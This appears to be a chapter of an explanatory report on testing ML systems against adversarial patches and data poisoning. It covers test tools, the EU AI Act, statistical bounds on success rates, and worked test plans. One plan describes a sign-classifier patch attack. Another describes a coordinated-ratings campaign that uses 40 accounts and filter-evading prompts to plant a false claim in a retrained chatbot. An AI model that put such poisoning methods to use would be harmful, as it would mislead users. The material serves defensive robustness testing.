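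Restoring the old weights leaves the poisoned votes in the provider's records, and the fault may return if the next training run includes them. The provider therefore has to delete the attacker's data and retrain every later version it wants to keep. If it had grouped the data by account, it would only have to retrain the models trained on groups that contained the attacker's accounts.

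## Standard test cases and the statement of residual risk, 2018–2026

Most of the attacks described so far began as separate experiments, each with its own code, pictures and measure of success. Anyone who wanted to test a product had to rebuild them, as Wang and colleagues did with three sticker attacks before trying them on cars. From 2018 onwards, companies and public bodies published more of this material in reusable form, but testers still have to decide what kind of attacker to assume and what result is good enough.

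### Shared attack code and fixed scenarios

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM released in 2018, is a software library of attacks and defences. It includes Brown and colleagues' patch, so a tester can run that attack without rewriting it. The tester chooses the model, the pictures and the number of trials.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, built on ART in its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2021) judged that the few existing methods for testing defences lacked rigour. It released Armory, a testbed that runs known attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions. Google Research added a set of "test dummies", defences known to be broken, so that evaluators could practise finding the faults. If a tester can't break a dummy, his failure to break a real defence is weak evidence that the defence works. The Pentagon's operational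 test office, DOT&E, also recommends these tools.

Each scenario in Armory's *Scenarios* combines a dataset with an attacker's goal and a set of measures, and most also include a baseline attack and defence. One patch scenario, Dynamic APRICOT, uses photographs of 15 scenes containing a green panel. The photographs cover three panel shapes, three distances, three heights and three camera angles. A program replaces the green with the attacker's patch and adjusts the patch to match the recorded lighting. Testers can therefore design a new patch for each defence, which they can't do with the original APRICOT photographs. The scenario leaves out printing errors because the patch is added digitally.

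The baseline defence is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in a picture. It gave no protection against patches in two Armory evaluations, so beating it is very weak evidence that a new defence works. In the *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks produced the target label in 99% of cases both with and without compression. The other attack succeeded in 61% of cases with compression and 56% without. On overhead pictures, the *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* gives a detector's average precision as 28.4% without a patch and 14.2% with a 50-by-50-pixel patch. Compression lowered these scores to 23.2% and 13.9%.

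In Armory's poisoning scenarios, the attacker tampers with training data such as road-sign pictures or sound recordings. The baseline defences include a "random filter", which removes training examples at random, and a "perfect filter", which removes exactly the poisoned ones. These provide lower and upper benchmarks for what a filter could achieve. Someone testing a system that learns from user ratings can reuse both controls but has to build the accounts, votes and retraining schedule.

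Dioptra, an open-source platform from NIST, runs combinations of models, attacks and defences and records the settings so that others can repeat the test. HEART, an IBM extension of ART, adds "attack cards" that describe when to use an attack and why it might fail. HEART's *Patch Attack* card lists a badly sized or placed patch and changes in lighting among the causes of failure. Its sample results come from a different attack, which makes faint changes to the whole picture. With the same model and dataset, accuracy fell by 15 points in a run on 50 pictures and by 6 points in a run on 100. Chance alone could produce that gap in such small samples.

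Testers also have to agree on which pictures to count when they calculate accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly. Under attack, 60 of those 80 stay correct, and the 20 it originally got wrong stay wrong. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* defines robust accuracy over all the pictures, which gives 60%, and adversarial accuracy over those that were correct before the attack, which gives 75%. If testers label either figure only "accuracy under attack", readers can't tell which measure they used.

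### Ten stored patches for 127 networks

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten ready-made patches, which saves testers the time and computing power needed to make a new one for every network. Each patch has its own target label and was built to fool three older networks at once. The researchers pasted each patch, measuring 50 by 50 pixels or about 5% of the picture, into the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures with random shifts and rotations. The table shows results for some of the 127 networks they tested.

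| Network | Used to make the patches | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training (Salman) | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Network trained on far more pictures (Yalniz, second model) | No | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

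The patches rarely produced the target label on networks that Pintor and colleagues had not used to make them, but they still caused many errors. Some of these errors may have occurred because the patches lay fairly near the centre and covered part of the object, so the researchers also tested random patterns. A network's accuracy on clean images predicted its accuracy under random patterns better than its accuracy under the optimised patches.

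A good score in this test can be misleading. Inception v3 gave the target label in 10.6% of cases in this test, but in 74.1% when Karmon and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of its weights and a patch less than half the size. The two tests used different target labels and positions, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Pintor and colleagues call their method an approximate first check. It can reveal a real weakness, but passing it shows only that a network resisted ten patches designed for other networks.

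### Test guides

OWASP (2025) published the AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. The guide offers repeatable test cases for an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data. One of its 32 tests covers evasion, and three cover poisoning at runtime, in training sets and in fine-tuning.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends using the same model version and settings as the live product, repeating each test because outputs can vary, and testing again after every fix. Under its instructions for prompt injection (malicious commands in a model's input), a test fails if the harm is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is. For AI agents, it also advises testers to report success rates and list the threats they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings". Both recommendations would apply equally well to tests of patches and ratings.

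| Resource | What it provides | What the tester still decides |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Code for attacks and defences | Model, attacker and number of trials |
| Armory | Complete scenarios with baseline results | Whether the scenario resembles the product |
| ImageNet-Patch | Ten patches and a fixed set of pictures | How to attack the actual network |
| Dioptra | A way to run and record experiments | Which experiments to run |
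| HEART | Attack cards and definitions of measures | Sample size and acceptable result |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Common terms for attacks and defences | Which attacks matter for the product |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques and past cases | How likely they are in this setting |
| AI Testing Guide | A list of 32 tests | Which tests apply and how much risk to accept |

### Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act

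Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. They must judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. They must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs and influence later operation. This could cover a chatbot that learns to flatter users from their honest votes. A separate paragraph on deliberate attacks requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples, which include patches.

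*Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026), an article by the security company NVISO, concludes that testing against such attacks is a legal expectation for systems within the law's scope. The law sets no acceptable attack success rate or minimum number of trials. Harmonised standards are meant to supply more of this detail, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the European Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties.

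According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the starting dates are now 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. These dates, set by a later law, replace the August 2026 date that NVISO gives.

These articles may not cover either system in the test cases below. They do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, and an ordinary chatbot is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. Article 9 is still a useful model for both because it connects a threshold set before the test to a decision about the remaining risk.

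### What 300 trials without a success establish

Suppose an attack succeeds with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a success | Upper limit on the attack's success rate |
|---|---|
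| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the exact 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, at least one attack would succeed in more than 95% of such sets of trials. Wang and colleagues drove past each altered sign three times, and three trials without a success give a limit of 63%. Some results in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, a test in simulated streets, come from 20 examples, which would give a limit of 14% if no attack succeeded.

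The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. A tester who photographs ten patches 30 times each has tried only ten patches. If none succeeds, the upper limit on the share of patches that work is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

Requiring zero successes is also strict. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Showing a rate below 1% takes 473 trials if one success is allowed and 628 if two are. The tester must choose a plan in advance, because adding trials only after a bad result gives the system extra chances to pass, and the confidence level no longer holds.

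The limit applies only to the attack that the tester repeated. More trials of that attack would never reveal whether an adaptive one succeeds.

### Test case: a patch on a sign classifier

The thresholds in this test case and the next are examples. A real operator would set its own thresholds according to the harm an error could cause.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Asset | The label that a driver-assistance system gives to a stop sign |
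| Goal | Any wrong label |
| Knowledge | White-box, including the defence |
| Access | The attacker can stick a printed square on the sign but cannot edit image files |
| Budget | One square, up to 12 cm wide on a 75-cm sign |
| Defence | PatchCleanser, with a classifier trained on masked pictures |
| Measure | Share of approaches in which the most frequent label between 30 and 10 metres is wrong |
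| Pass criterion | No success in 300 approaches; the defence lowers clean accuracy by at most one point on 10,000 stored pictures |

PatchCleanser certified only 60% of road-sign pictures in Saxena and colleagues' tests, so the road trial also covers uncertified signs and variations in light and cropping.

1. Drive past unaltered stop signs at many sites, speeds and times of day with the defence on, until the system has read the sign correctly on 300 approaches. Record the approaches on which it misreads the sign as ordinary errors.
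2. Switch the defence off and try 50 patches designed for the undefended classifier. If fewer than 25 succeed, the attack is too weak, and the tester has to improve it before continuing.
3. Switch the defence on and make a new patch for each of the 300 approaches. Optimise it against the classifier and the defence together, over varied positions, distances, angles, lighting and printer colours. Increase the number of steps until success in simulation stops rising.
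4. Make ten versions of each patch from different random starts, and print the one that works best in simulation.
5. Repeat each approach once with the patch and once with a plain grey square of the same size in the same place.

The tester prints the best of ten versions because a real attacker would also try patches at home first. If each random patch had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. The grey square helps to explain a failure, because if it also causes a wrong label, the classifier cannot cope with a partly covered sign and an attacker needs no optimisation.

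The procedure takes at least 950 drives. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs take at least ten hours, so 950 would take more than 300 hours. An operator who cannot do that many can run 59 approaches and accept a limit of 5%, as long as he reports it.

If no patch succeeds, the statement of residual risk could read:

> In 300 approaches, no printed square patch of up to 12 centimetres made the system misread a stop sign that it had read correctly without one. The testers designed the patches with full knowledge of the classifier and its defence. At 95% confidence, this attack succeeds in less than 1% of approaches. The testers did not try larger or multiple patches, projected light, or attacks on the detector, the part of the camera system that finds the sign. The head of vehicle safety accepts the measured risk until the camera, classifier or defence changes. She has not accepted the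 untested risks and has ordered a separate test of attacks on the detector.

The 1% is the risk each time a vehicle approaches a sign that somebody has patched. Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a day and one in 100,000 carries a patch. The fleet would then pass ten patched signs a day and misread at most one every ten days on average. The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and no road trial of the classifier can supply the real one. An average is also a poor guide to the risk at one dangerous junction that an attacker has chosen.

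### Test case: coordinated ratings on a model retrained weekly

OWASP points out that when a model keeps training on data from its users, part of its training data sits in the live system. The test therefore has to run on a copy of the whole service, with the simulated attacker submitting votes through the same interface as everyone else. If testers put the votes straight into the training file, they bypass the account checks and filters they are supposed to test.

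| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Asset | The factual answers of a chatbot that retrains each week on 20,000 user ratings |
| Goal | The chatbot states a chosen false claim in open answers |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the cap and the filter, and can question each new model |
| Access | Prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes; the model writes the responses |
| Budget | 40 accounts for four weeks, with 200 accepted ratings a week, a poisoning ratio of 1% |
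| Defences | A cap of five ratings per account per week; a filter for near-duplicate prompts |
| Measure | Share of four-week campaigns that succeed |
| Pass criterion | No success in 59 campaigns; the filter rejects at most 2% of honest ratings |

A campaign succeeds if, after any of the four retraining runs, the false claim appears in at least nine more of the poisoned model's 300 open answers than of a control model's. The control model is trained on the same honest ratings but none of the attacker's.

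1. Choose 59 false claims that the current model almost never makes.
2. Write one false claim directly into the training data of a spare model, a method that worked in Hillel and colleagues' tests. If the spare model does not repeat the claim, the test questions cannot detect a planted falsehood and need rewriting.
3. Run ten campaigns with the cap and filter off, and let each account submit 50 ratings a week. This is the undefended baseline.
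4. Run the 59 campaigns with the defences on. Each week, train a poisoned model and its control, and put the 300 questions to both.
5. After each retraining run, let the attacker question the new model and change his prompts. He looks for wordings that make the model produce the false sentence about half the time, and rewords any prompts that the filter caught.
6. If a campaign succeeds, keep retraining that model on honest ratings alone, and record how many weeks the claim lasts.

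If none of the ten undefended campaigns succeeds, the system may still be safe from this attack, but the tester can't credit the cap or the filter for that. In earlier experiments, false facts planted through votes mostly did not appear in open answers, so this outcome is quite possible.

Each campaign counts as one trial, however many questions the tester asks. If one poisoned model gives no false answers to 300 questions, that model rarely makes the claim, but a different set of votes might have planted it. Planting all 59 claims in one model would take less training, but the results would then depend on a single series of training runs.

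The main test takes 59 × 4 × 2 = 472 training runs. If each run takes an hour, which is longer than Hillel and colleagues needed for a small model, the test takes about 20 days on one graphics processor. A large commercial model would require far more computation, so a provider would probably test a smaller copy and assume that the full model behaves similarly.

If every campaign fails, the statement could read:

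> The testers ran 59 four-week campaigns on a smaller copy of the chatbot's model, in which an attacker with 40 accounts tried to make it state a false claim. A campaign succeeded if the claim appeared in at least nine more of 300 open answers than it did with an unpoisoned model. None succeeded, which means that, at 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of such campaigns would. The testers did not try more accounts, longer campaigns, trigger words, insecure code or dishonest staff. The test can also miss a false claim that appears in up to 2% of answers. The head of product accepts the measured risk for three months. During that time, the company will keep each week's ratings and models so that it can remove an attacker's votes and retrain.

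A limit of 5% per campaign is weak protection against a persistent attacker. If the true rate were 5%, an attacker who tried 20 different claims would have a 64% chance of planting at least one. A provider that considers this risk too high can run 300 campaigns to lower the limit to 1%, or make new accounts harder to open.

### The argument that most companies do not need robust models

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, 2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies should not, for now, build robust models, meaning models that an attacker cannot easily mislead. Such models cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company that is rarely attacked may lose more than it gains.

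They compare the two costs in a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacked inputs than on others. If an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the robust model breaks even when

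z = A × p

With a baseline accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model's accuracy can drop by at most 0.95 points, to 94.05%. If attacks make up one input in 100,000, the largest acceptable drop is less than a thousandth of a point.

Raff and colleagues also judge how likely each kind of attack is for an average company. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, but put the probability of poisoning close to zero. White-box attacks seem impractical to them because an attacker who has already broken into a company usually has easier ways to do harm. For example, a person who can alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the written diagnosis.

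They then examine eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, and find that cheaper controls could have dealt with most of them. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. In-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made this much harder. A printed patch on a hat can stop a system from recognising the wearer's face, but it may also attract a guard's attention. For Tay, they recommend that a person review incoming data and each new version before release, which costs much less than building a robust model.

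Some test results support their scepticism. Most of the black-box stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed, and the ImageNet-Patch stickers rarely produced their target label on networks that were not used to design them.

### The case for testing where harm is severe

The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues recognise that an attack can cost far more than an ordinary error, because a fraudster may move stolen money beyond recovery. If an attack costs R times as much as an ordinary error, their formula gives

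z = R × p × A / (1 − p + R × p)

With an accuracy of 95%, attacks on one input in 100,000 and R = 1,000, the robust model can give up about 0.94 percentage points, a thousand times more than if all errors did equal harm. The harm from misreading a stop sign could plausibly justify a ratio that high. OWASP AI Exchange similarly warns testers not to dismiss high-impact outcomes just because they are rare.

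The probabilities are also judgements rather than measurements. Raff and colleagues found no black-box poisoning among their cases, but they had excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, and many false ratings come from such attacks. Bursztein's account of false reports to Gmail shows that some services do face repeated poisoning attempts. Raff and colleagues' main remedy for poisoning is a digital signature on each piece of data and its label. This detects data that has been altered, so it does not stop false votes.

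Cheaper controls are also less useful on a public road. A company can require a credit card before anyone queries its model, but it can't stop people from putting stickers on signs. Anyone who buys a car also gets the classifier inside it. In one of Raff and colleagues' own cases, people could take apart an antivirus program on their computers and learn how to evade it. They concluded that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies in that case, and the same reasoning applies to a car.

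They also accept that some organisations need robust models now, including governments, financial institutions and suppliers whose models other companies build into their products. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as ordinary security improves, so they recommend that other companies plan for robustness in the long term. Their argument against buying an expensive defence by default doesn't apply to testing, which can also show that a company doesn't need the defence.

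### Facts that would settle the question

Both sides could use a more general form of the formula, with measured failure rates in place of the assumption that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. A defence pays for itself, leaving aside the cost of building it, if

p × R × (failure rate under attack without it − failure rate under attack with it) > (1 − p) × z

Suppose R is 1,000 and the defence lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, as PatchCleanser did on ImageNet. If every attack succeeds without the defence and none succeeds with it, the defence is worth using once about one input in 111,000 is an attack. If only 6.67% of attacks succeed without it, as in the car tests overall, attacks have to be 15 times as common, at about one input in 7,400. Only testing can establish how often attacks succeed with and without the defence.

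The cost of building the defence, per prediction, depends on how often the company uses the model. A defence that costs an extra million dollars adds one cent to each of 100 million predictions, but ten dollars to each of 100,000. A small company with a specialised model can therefore face a higher cost per prediction than a large company, even if their attackers and potential losses are the same.

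A company can estimate p by checking a random sample of inputs, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If a sample of 3,000 contains no attack, p is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. To show that p is below one in 111,000, the company would have to check about 333,000 inputs, and the checkers would have to recognise every attack. Recognising every attack is feasible for patches, which people can see, but much harder for false votes, which may look like honest ones.

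For the sign classifier, the decision therefore depends mainly on how often people put patches on signs and whether the car brakes correctly despite a wrong label, for example because a map also records the stop sign. For the chatbot, it depends on how many accounts an attacker can open, how much harm a planted claim could do before anyone notices, and whether a reviewer would catch the claim before release. A company that cannot estimate these factors can still compare the cost of a test with the worst harm it would be responsible for.
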